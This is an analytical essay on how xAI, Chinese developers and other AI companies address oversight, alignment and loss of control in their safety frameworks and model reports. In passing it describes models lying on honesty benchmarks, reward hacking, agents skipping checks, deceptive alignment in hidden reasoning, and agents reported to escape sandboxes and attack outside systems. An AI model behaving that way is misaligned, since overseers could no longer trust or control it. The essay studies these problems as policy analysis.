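xAI had explained the idea better three years earlier. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the post that introduced the first Grok model, "scalable oversight with tool assistance" came first in a list of five research directions. People struggle to give consistent feedback on long code or complicated reasoning, the company wrote. AI could help by looking up references, checking intermediate steps with outside tools and asking a person when necessary. The aim was to make the best use of the time of xAI's "AI tutors", the people who teach Grok.

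This is a recognisable method, in which the AI does the checking that machines do well and a person still gives the feedback. It combines the roles of grader and assistant, and without the AI the tutors would have worked more slowly. Its purpose was narrower than alignment. xAI presented the five directions as ways to overcome the limits of current systems, above all their unreliable reasoning, so the main benefit would be fewer false answers. A better way to verify calculations would not necessarily help a tutor notice a model that behaves well only while somebody is checking.

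Two other items on the list were closer to safety. xAI wanted to apply formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should, to areas that included some aspects of AI safety. It also wanted to make reward models and monitoring systems, the AI systems that grade and watch other models, harder to fool. This research would have helped with one of the hardest parts of oversight.

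It is hard to tell what became of the 2023 aim. xAI now uses the name SpaceXSI, and its *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) heads a list of the company's posts since November 2023. None of the titles concerns oversight research. The closest is PromptIDE, a tool for writing prompts and studying how models work internally, which xAI released three days after announcing Grok. Most of the others are about products, customers and funding. On its *Trust & Safety* page, the company says it is hiring safety researchers but names no project.

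xAI may well do work on oversight that it keeps to itself, but unlike Google DeepMind it has published too little for outsiders to know what that work is about.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the August 2025 framework soon after it appeared and concluded that xAI was not thinking seriously about catastrophic risks. He mainly criticized the framework's use of MASK to judge loss of control.

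In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model also gets the question in a neutral setting, and conflicting answers count as a lie. Stein-Perlman objected that this measures whether a model will say what a prompt pushes it to say, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model with secret goals could pass easily by being honest until people trusted it. He thought no existing benchmark could give much evidence against that possibility, and he preferred alignment audits and control measures that limit the damage a misaligned model could do.

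He also thought a limit of 50 per cent was far too high. It is even looser than it looks, because a model can avoid lying without telling the truth. He noted that Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases and was honest in only 14 per cent, with evasions and similar answers making up the rest.

About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9 per cent of cases. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that people would use it for programming rather than as a general assistant, but the framework allowed no such exception. The Decoder reported that Grok 4.1, later that year, lied in 46 or 49 per cent of cases depending on the mode, just under the limit and up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. Its sycophancy rate rose from 7 to 19 per cent in the mode that reasons before answering.

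The June 2026 version of the framework addresses some of Stein-Perlman's criticisms. It no longer relies on MASK, and it describes simulated deployments, sandbox tests of agents and monitoring after release, which are closer to what he asked for. He had complained that xAI gave no evidence for its claim to be secure against determined thieves outside government. xAI now cites a recognised security standard and formal evaluations of its controls, and lists insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats it plans for. He had also found it unclear whether the limits applied to internal use, and the framework now covers a model's development and use as well as its release.

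xAI removed its numerical limit on lying instead of lowering it, so a model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time would no longer break any published rule. xAI also dropped its plan to track how much of the company's code Grok writes, which Stein-Perlman had praised. He worries that a model may behave well because it suspects a test, and xAI's only response has been to repeat that it is working on more realistic evaluations. Good oversight would address this worry, but xAI has not described any. Stein-Perlman thinks people will probably need powerful AI to speed up safety research dramatically, so he would presumably welcome a serious attempt at such oversight.

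### Graders, honesty and self-improvement in the Grok reports

xAI's model reports contain more about AI's role than its framework does, although the company was slow to start writing them. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, as Nolan (2025) reported, despite Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI. The report followed in August. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company illustrated loss of control with "a hypothetical rogue AI" that steals a copy of itself by manipulating people and hacking systems.

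xAI now reports using AI as a grader in safety training. According to its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests using human feedback, rewards that software can verify and "model-based grading". A separate grader model then judges whether the finished model refuses correctly. For Grok 4.6, the company had Grok 4.5 models write training examples and used AI checks to remove the problematic ones. This is AI-assisted alignment in a modest sense, but xAI does not report how often the graders are wrong. Grading whether a model refused is also much easier than judging work that people cannot follow.

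xAI reports dishonesty rates of 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 1.9 per cent for Grok 4.6, down from almost 50 per cent for Grok 4.1 a few months earlier. Some of the fall comes from a new version of the test, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a fair correction for the mammoth question, but it gives the grader a lot of discretion, and a grader that was too generous would excuse real lies. The Grok 4.5 report calls the result a "release indicator" rather than something a model passes or fails.

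That report includes a more useful test for overseeing agents, FalseClaimBench, which compares what an agent claims to have done with the state of the files it leaves behind. Grok 4.5 scored 84 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 59, so even the best agent failed a fair number of cases. Outsiders cannot easily check the benchmark because it is xAI's own. The company left the test out of its next report.

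xAI's reports now cover loss of control in less detail. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has a section on it, but the two reports that followed the June framework do not. They cover honesty and sycophancy under the heading "Behaviors", and xAI reports no results from the sandbox tests of agents that the framework describes as a defence against loss of control.

A section on "R&D enablement" takes their place and treats automated AI research as an achievement. xAI writes that models able to contribute to their own training will help it build more capable models, and that it measures Grok's "progress toward this goal". Its main test has 29 tasks from its engineers' daily work. Grok 4.6 scored 61.1 per cent, compared with 55.8 for Opus 4.8 and 52.6 for Opus 5, though the test may favour Grok because it is based on xAI's work and run in xAI's software.

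One of the example tasks is diagnosing reward hacking in training runs. This is alignment work, so an engineer who gives it to Grok is using AI to assist human alignment researchers. But xAI reports only a combined score, so readers can't tell whether Grok is good at this task or only at others, such as debugging the computers that run the training. xAI values Grok's skill at these tasks as a way to make Grok more capable, and does not connect it with the oversight it promised weeks earlier.

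### Musk's alternative: an AI that wants the truth

Musk has proposed a different route to safety. He launched xAI in July 2023 to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tries to understand the nature of the universe, according to Wccftech's *Meet Grok*. He argued that year that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are an interesting part of the universe it studies. He compared this with human attitudes towards chimpanzees, which people could exterminate but are glad to have around. He has also argued that training an AI to say what is politically acceptable instead of what is true teaches it to lie.

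The main objection is that accurate beliefs do not determine goals, so training Grok to believe true things would make it better informed about humanity without making it care about people. Two people can agree on every fact about a river and still disagree about whether to dam it. Similarly, an AI could know precisely what makes people suffer and be indifferent to it, or use the knowledge against them. Safety researchers call this general point the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

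Musk could reply that curiosity is itself the goal he wants to give the AI. That is a stronger argument, but being interesting to an AI would do little to protect people. Biologists find mice interesting and keep them in cages. People find chimpanzees interesting too, but chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people want their land for other things. An AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would also have a reason to gather more computers and instruments and, like Russell's coffee robot, to avoid being switched off. Stein-Perlman raises a version of this objection and adds that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably curious or reliably honest.

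Musk's argument about lying is stronger, because an AI that told the truth about its own plans would be far easier to oversee than one that hid them. But an AI that seeks the truth may still lie to others.

In its reports, xAI equates truth-seeking with correct, up-to-date and verifiable answers. For example, it found unsupported claims in 1.7 per cent of Grok 4.6's answers to factual questions. But a model with a perfect score could still have any goal. Even if Musk is right that a curious AI would be safe, xAI has to find out whether Grok has that goal or has only learned to produce text suggesting that it does. For a system more capable than its supervisors, that would require scalable oversight, which the company has yet to describe.

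## Chinese developers: shared commitments, state-backed frameworks and company research

xAI has at least published a safety framework that outsiders can criticise. The main Chinese developers had no such company policy when outside reviewers last looked, and most of the detailed writing on AI risk in China comes from other bodies. A national standards committee issues government guidance. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has written a framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In November 2026 Concordia published another with staff of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), a developer that grew out of Tsinghua University.

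The committee and the laboratory both treat self-improving AI and loss of control as dangers. The clearest use of AI for safety work in these documents is to screen or monitor other AI. This approach suits Chinese developers poorly because they release many of their best models as open weights, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without the monitor.

### A promise made in Seoul

Z.ai, one of the original Seoul signatories, was due to publish a safety framework by early 2025. When METR counted in December 2025, no Chinese company had one, so Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi all lacked a framework at that date. The Future of Life Institute later reported, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had none, more than a year after Z.ai's deadline.

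The institute's reviewers thought the three companies relied too much on the state, and wrote that deferring entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The companies could answer that a regulator's rule constrains them more than a policy they can rewrite themselves, as xAI has done three times. That is a fair point about misuse, where a regulator can specify what a company must block. It is weaker for alignment, because nobody yet knows how to align a much more capable system, and a company ordered to keep control of its models would still have to work out how.

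The three companies do some safety work without a framework. The institute credits Z.ai with building safety research into its products, preparing for incidents and guarding against threats when its own staff use its models. Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud has disclosed more than its Chinese peers about how prone its models are to misaligned behaviour, and it divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and its security team. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter, covered a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's limits on the hacking abilities of its Kimi models.

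Outsiders would find it hard to judge how well any of this works. Many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai built a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later removed it from its website and said that it would publish future findings through state databases. Colville concludes that even a laboratory that wants to disclose something depends on the government for the means to do it.

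### Government guidance on AI that improves itself

The standards committee TC260 works under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025) call it the country's most influential AI standards body in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. It published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. According to Lin (2025) in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, the government drafted the second version with research organisations and leading companies. Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

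A third version followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260, a Chinese government committee, writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own. It asks people to watch for AI developing faster than humans can foresee and control, or in an unexpected direction. Less than three months earlier, xAI had called loss-of-control scenarios speculative, so on this point the committee is closer than xAI to Wang, at Meta.

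The committee names innovation as the first priority and does not conclude that anyone should slow down. It describes preventing risk as the start and end point of governance, makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles, and gives AI agents their own risk management framework in an appendix.

TC260 organises the document around types of risk, technical countermeasures, governance measures and guidelines for people who build or use AI. Alignment does not appear in any chapter or appendix title, but it could fit under the countermeasures for "inherent" risks (those that come from the AI itself rather than from how people use it) and in the guidelines for research and development. The document has to serve everyone from model developers to ordinary users, so it is an unlikely place for a plan to solve alignment, as is Microsoft's framework.

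In May 2026 China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Developers must get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the founder and head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world.

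The rule assumes that agents will sometimes misbehave and that people can still catch them and repair the damage. That assumption fits the "bounded" incidents of 2026 better than the case in which a misaligned agent corrupts its successor. As Reuters describes it, the rule lets companies choose how to comply, but staff cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so a developer that takes the rule seriously will probably need AI monitors.

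On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, asked for particular vigilance over advanced models that get round their sandboxes and attack outside production systems. Officials had in mind OpenAI's agents, which had done this in July. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote later that month that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He is worried that AI developed elsewhere will be used against China, which aligning Chinese models would not prevent.

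Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They rely on obligations for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a more measured pace in September, the state newspaper China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The foreign ministry's spokesman criticised fearmongering and confrontation and asked all parties to develop AI openly and inclusively. Both objected to an arrangement that three American companies had proposed and that left China out, not to slowing down as such.

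Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI but differ over how to frame and rank them. If so, Chinese officials face the same difficulty as Zuckerberg and Wang. A government that puts innovation first and expects AI to speed up AI development needs safety work to keep pace. It can either use AI for that work or limit the acceleration, which is politically awkward when the loudest calls for limits come from a rival country.

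In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, published a report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. In the preface, CAICT writes that defences for AI are still at an exploratory stage, that testing is becoming harder and that traditional management methods do not fit. It adds that industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Chinese companies for much the same thing.

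### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and the second in July 2026. It resembles an American company's framework far more than TC260's guidance does, but nobody has to follow it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists it among independent proposals and groups the Chinese regulator's framework with regional efforts such as the EU's. Concordia presumably agrees with this classification, since its own Tse is one of the paper's many authors.

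The Shanghai framework sets red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safeguards. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. A model goes into a green, yellow or red zone according to its risk. Developers may release green models with ordinary precautions, yellow models need extra safeguards and authorisation, and red models call for restrictions on deployment or even on development.

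The risk depends partly on what the model can do, who might cause harm with it, and the setting in which people use it. A model that can find security holes in banking software is less dangerous if its developer checks every user's identity and monitors their requests, and more dangerous if criminals can run it on their own computers. The model itself can also be a source of harm, since a misaligned model can do damage that no user intended.

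The laboratory has also tested models against the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven kinds of risk, including scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, and uncontrolled autonomous AI research. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also examine automated AI research as a danger, but xAI's framework still does not.

A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, studies "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for the worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. For example, an agent that once finished a job faster by skipping a check might save that as a useful trick and skip the check on every later job, even though nobody had retrained it. This is a much smaller kind of self-improvement than an AI building its successor, but agents can do it now. It also means that a developer's pre-release tests may no longer describe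 the agent after a month of use, which is a modest version of Suleyman's complaint that a self-improving system would need aligning "constantly".

The same update includes a "red-blue teaming" framework for automatically patching software vulnerabilities, in which an attacking side looks for weaknesses and a defending side repairs them. This is cybersecurity work, since the AI repairs ordinary software, and it counts as AI-assisted safety only in a broad sense. A developer would learn little from it about whether the AI doing the repairs is aligned.

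Concordia AI runs its own testing programme, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported from its first-quarter results that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This is roughly what one would expect from the incentives. Companies know how to train a model to refuse a request for a weapon recipe, and regulators notice when it complies. A model's hidden tendency to deceive is harder to measure and has so far had few consequences for its developer.

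The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which Yi Zeng directs, uses OpenAI's term "superalignment" in its name. The laboratory contributed to *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the risks of frontier AI. Zeng also sat on the panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. The laboratory's partners on the benchmark are other institutes and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so its work shows what Chinese academics study but is little evidence of what Chinese companies plan to do.

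### The framework Z.ai helped to write

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Shanghai framework to models that anyone can download. Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai. The document makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to anything, so it is a poor substitute for the company policy that Z.ai promised in Seoul. But it does contain thresholds, tests and conditions for withholding a model, which Z.ai staff helped to write.

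Tse and colleagues start from a weakness in the original Shanghai framework, which lets a developer keep a yellow-zone model tolerable by checking who its users are, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use it. These measures depend on the developer running the model, and most of them stop working once people have their own copies.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
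|---|---|---|
| Guard models that screen prompts and replies | The developer runs and updates them | Anyone can switch them off |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer sees how people use the model | The developer sees only indirect signs |
| Safety training | Shapes every answer | Lasts until somebody retrains the model |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | The model never learns it | Holds up best, though a user can supply the material |
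| Withdrawing the model | Possible at any time | Impossible |

Guard models are the clearest example in the document of AI overseeing AI. A guard is a separate model that checks each prompt for malicious intent and each reply before the user sees it. Tse and colleagues admit that anyone with the weights can trivially bypass a guard, but they still recommend guards because they prevent accidents, deter unskilled attackers and give other developers something to build on. They present these as reasons to take a simple precaution, which is sensible, and not as the basis for a safety strategy, which would be weak.

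They recommend setting danger thresholds at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones. Before releasing an open model, a developer should train it further, as a skilled group attacking it would, and judge it by what it can then do. Most people could not remove a model's safeguards themselves, but once one group has done so, they can download the modified version.

Developers should release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red-zone model while they re-evaluate it. If a model turns out to be in the red zone after release, nobody can recall it, and hosting sites and other developers can only limit the damage.

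Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. In August 2026 the company cited the danger that people could use the model for both defence and attack. It let selected security partners test the model first, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* puts the delay at two weeks. The company also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). In the same article, a researcher at Concordia said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds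 before.

That praise should be discounted somewhat, because it comes from an organisation that published a framework with Z.ai three months later. Two weeks is also short next to the months that Zuckerberg says Meta spent on Muse. But the order of events matters more. Z.ai tested first and released the weights last, and after the release its screening and monitoring systems protected only people who kept using Z.ai's service.

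Tse and colleagues also want the amount of testing to depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model beyond the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it needs only light measures. They reason that a model adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But this standard loosens each time an American company releases something stronger, and a model's ability to help with an attack does not shrink because a better one exists. Tse and colleagues partly recognize this problem, warning that small increases in risk can add up over many releases and asking developers to review their thresholds periodically.

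### Why they leave out loss of control

The open-weight framework covers misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes this risk worse than keeping the model closed. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. They keep the Shanghai framework's red lines, which include loss of control, so a developer who followed both documents would still test for it.

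Evidence from 2026 gives them some support. The best-known escapes involved closed models run by the companies that made them, and OpenAI's agents did not need published weights to attack Hugging Face. An open model also helped in the response. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to analyse the break-in after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, The Standard reports.

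Releasing a model openly limits how its developer can respond when it misbehaves. OpenAI could switch off its agents because it was running them, and it could stop its staff from using the model until it had better safeguards. If a downloaded model behaved in the same way, Z.ai could do neither. Tse and colleagues make this point about misuse elsewhere, and they recommend caution without waiting for a disaster to confirm the risk. The same reasoning should apply to loss of control.

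One reply is that each downloaded copy has an owner who can turn it off, so a developer can lose control of its model without humanity losing control. This holds for a copy that does what its owner wants or misbehaves where the owner can see it, but not for one that has escaped its owner's control. Chinese models have shown some of the skill needed to escape. In August, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it.

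Tse and colleagues warn that long internal reasoning gives a model more room for what they call deceptive alignment, in which it forms a harmful intention while its visible answers stay acceptable. They want developers to state in each model's documentation whether the model reasons at length, whether a monitor reads all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. A developer that followed this advice would have to explain its use of AI monitors more fully than xAI explains scalable oversight.

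### Alignment that has to survive a download

A company that publishes a model's weights can contain the model, as Nadella recommends, only until release. After that, as Tse and colleagues point out, safety training is the only one of the company's safeguards that still applies. An open-weight developer therefore depends more on alignment than Microsoft does.

Safety training is fragile, though. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and an attacker can prompt the aligned model to write those examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a hospital that adapts an open model to its own records might unknowingly make it less safe. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have done little better, and researchers have broken some of the best methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

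Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better than patching a model after training. Filtered models resist later tampering far more strongly, with no loss on unrelated tasks. This method suits dangerous knowledge, since a developer can remove papers on nerve agents, for example. It is much harder to see what a developer would remove to stop a model from cheating on its tasks, because models largely learn to cheat during training on the tasks themselves.

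This affects which of AI's roles in alignment would be useful to a Chinese developer. An AI grader is used before release, so its effect stays in the weights unless later training removes it. An AI monitor on the company's servers does not cover copies of the model run elsewhere. If the developer published an AI tester with the model, a hospital could rerun the tests after adapting the model. Similarly, Tse and colleagues praise developers who release a safety classifier alongside the weights, and recommend repeating safety tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes.

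Open weights also let outsiders do alignment research that closed models do not permit, including much of the work on what happens inside a model, which requires direct access to its parameters. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of openness. Chinese companies that release weights give alignment researchers everywhere models to study, which is a contribution even from a developer that publishes no alignment plan. This helps less with the most capable systems, because researchers can only study what companies release.

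In July 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said that AI security comes from openness rather than from barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. By late October it had new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI did not think they would end open-weight releases. Tang had a commercial reason to make this argument. It resembles Zuckerberg's, since both men expect safety to come from many people having powerful AI.

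If a model's weights are openly released, more people inspecting it will find more bugs, and defenders with their own copies can respond faster to an attack. Neither improves the model's goals. If inspection revealed a serious flaw, nobody could force a fix onto the copies already in use. Tse and colleagues note that updates work only if the people running the model choose to install them.

### Reward hacking in the companies' own research

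The companies' technical papers are a better guide to how they think about alignment than their policies. Colville searched several of them for signs of misbehaviour and found agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed the company's internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident at another organisation. This may be because it has not happened, or because a company would not put it in a paper.

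Every model he looked at had a problem with reward hacking. He illustrates it with a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and scored it by points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets, and it beat human players' scores without finishing the race.

In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably, with the words "No silver bullet" in its title. The team concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". In other words, a developer can't write a perfect test for good code, and the harder it trains a model to pass an imperfect one, the more likely the model is to find ways to pass without writing good code. DeepSeek also has a method for reducing reward hacking by agents, which Concordia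 covered in October.

Replacing a fixed test with an AI judge may help, because a judge can notice a trick that the test's author did not foresee. But the judge is also an imperfect objective. If the Qwen team is right, enough training will teach the model to fool the judge, and somebody will have to improve the judge each time this happens. This matches LeCun's description of alignment as constant repair with no final solution.

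How long people can keep doing those repairs depends on how quickly the models improve. For now, engineers can rewrite a grader that a coding agent has learned to exploit. If TC260 is right that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, the exploits will come faster and be harder to recognise, and Alibaba and DeepSeek will need AI to help find them. AI would at first assist alignment researchers, but its role would grow if engineers could no longer tell whether a repair had worked.

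## Why the documents say so little

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have published safety frameworks that give AI little or no part in alignment research, and the main Chinese developers had no company framework when outsiders last counted. There are at least five possible reasons. Safety frameworks may be the wrong place to look for a research plan. Companies may write only what the law requires. Their leaders may not believe in the danger. They may expect another company to solve the problem, or they may have plans that they don't publish. More than one of these could be true of the same company, and two outside assessments provide some evidence about which ones apply.

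### The two assessments

METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, quoting the documents at length and giving no grades, so readers can check its findings. All twelve companies described safeguards for the models they release. Eleven covered the security of model files, nine set capability thresholds, and eight named conditions for halting development. Six treated automated AI research as a danger. Only Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver had a category for misalignment or loss of control.

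METR looked for elements that many frameworks share, so it would not have listed a research plan that only one company had published. It also wrote before Meta, Microsoft and xAI revised their frameworks in 2026. METR proposed the idea of such frameworks and advised Amazon on Amazon's, so it has an interest in how well they work, but that hardly affects a count of what they contain.

The summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute is more ambitious and easier to dispute. The institute collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a 35-question survey. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged the grades. It chose the companies largely by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

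| Developer | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 46 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C or C+ (2.28) | D+ | 28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 40 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 9 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | 0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | 4 | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 0 | No |
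| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0 | No |

(The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of results and a C+ in the text, for the same score.)

The most relevant column here is existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for keeping highly advanced AI under control, its monitoring of the AI it uses internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. The institute thinks companies should have detailed research agendas that are "highly likely" to solve the main alignment and control problems very soon. No company has one, and none of the nine has published a numerical estimate of how likely its methods are to fail. Because the standard is so high, an F does little to distinguish weaker companies. Meta, which tests its models for loss of control and has published nine safety papers, received the same grade as DeepSeek, which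 had no framework and no papers.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of its own positions affect the grades. When grading information sharing, for example, it considers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This criterion should not affect the grades for existential safety. More seriously, the institute judged xAI on its August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced in December. The experts' individual grades are also confidential, so readers can't see where they disagreed.

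Mistral, the French developer that came last, told the news agency AFP that the institute's method did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, as the Chinese companies do, so its complaint is fair as it applies to monitoring. But a company that publishes a model's weights can still publish a plan for aligning it.

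The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy, so the grades cannot settle which one explains why the documents say so little. The survey answers and the counts of papers are more useful.

### The plans may be in other documents

A safety framework is a risk-management document, and risk management has a standard form. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into five stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing the rest to an acceptable level. This process suits a chemical plant, where engineers can choose from existing safeguards. None of the stages covers inventing new ones, which aligning much more capable AI would require.

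The Future of Life Institute also considers companies' alignment strategies separately from their frameworks, which it grades on how the companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks.

OpenAI keeps the two subjects apart as well. Its framework lists possible safeguards that the company would like to have against a misaligned model, including a second AI that supervises the first one's actions and a model that applies human values without being told to. In other publications, OpenAI says it hopes an automated researcher will help solve alignment. So a company may have this hope even if its framework doesn't mention it.

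But if frameworks are the wrong place to look, the plans should be somewhere else. The institute's survey asked each company whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence "controllable, safe and beneficial", and companies could answer that they had published one. OpenAI linked to an essay on its approach to alignment and to its alignment research blog, while Meta linked to its safety framework.

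That answer is strong evidence against this explanation in Meta's case. The company had a chance to name another document, and it chose the one that treats automated AI research as a danger to measure. It did not name Weston and Foerster's paper on co-improvement.

Microsoft's closest equivalent to a companion document is Suleyman's essay on humanist superintelligence, in which he mostly explains what kind of AI he wants to avoid. Amazon discusses its support for alignment research in the framework itself, so it evidently considered the subject appropriate there. xAI published a list of research aims in 2023, but the institute found no safety papers from the company.

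The institute's count is a rough measure. It leaves out model reports, where xAI describes its AI graders. It ends in May 2026, so it misses the Qwen team's June paper on reward hacking and the experiments that Li and colleagues ran with Muse Spark 1.1. It also counts minor and major papers equally. Still, the gap between Google DeepMind's 40 papers and Meta's nine is too large for these problems to explain.

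Anthropic also shows that a company can discuss AI's role in its framework. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it expects AI systems to be "responsible for much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment", and it acknowledges that systems capable of deception could undermine that work. The form of these documents explains why most companies leave the subject out of their frameworks, but not why some have no other document that covers it.

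### The law may not require a plan

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI to write, publish and comply with a framework. The passage on thresholds, quoted by METR, requires a company to describe how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 have matching rules on updates, according to the Future of Life Institute. All three laws also require transparency reports.

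The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about thresholds. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to defining measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also consider what it tends to do (its propensities).

That distinction matters for alignment. When a company following the code sets its tiers, it has to consider whether a model can disable the software that monitors it. How often the model tries to do so bears more directly on whether it is aligned, but companies can choose whether to include that. Meta does include some propensities, such as honesty under pressure.

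None of these rules, as METR and the institute describe them, requires a company to explain how it will align future models. The institute says it grades existential safety strategy partly because the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it.

The law's influence is visible in the companies' revisions. Microsoft added loss of control as a category in February 2026 and attributes that revision to the European code and the new state laws. Meta added the same category two months later, and the timing suggests regulation affected its revision too. xAI wrote one version for California and the next around the European code, from which it probably also borrowed the term "risk tiers".

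When new rules arrived, companies wrote more about loss of control but did not add plans for alignment research. One would expect this if they were writing for regulators.

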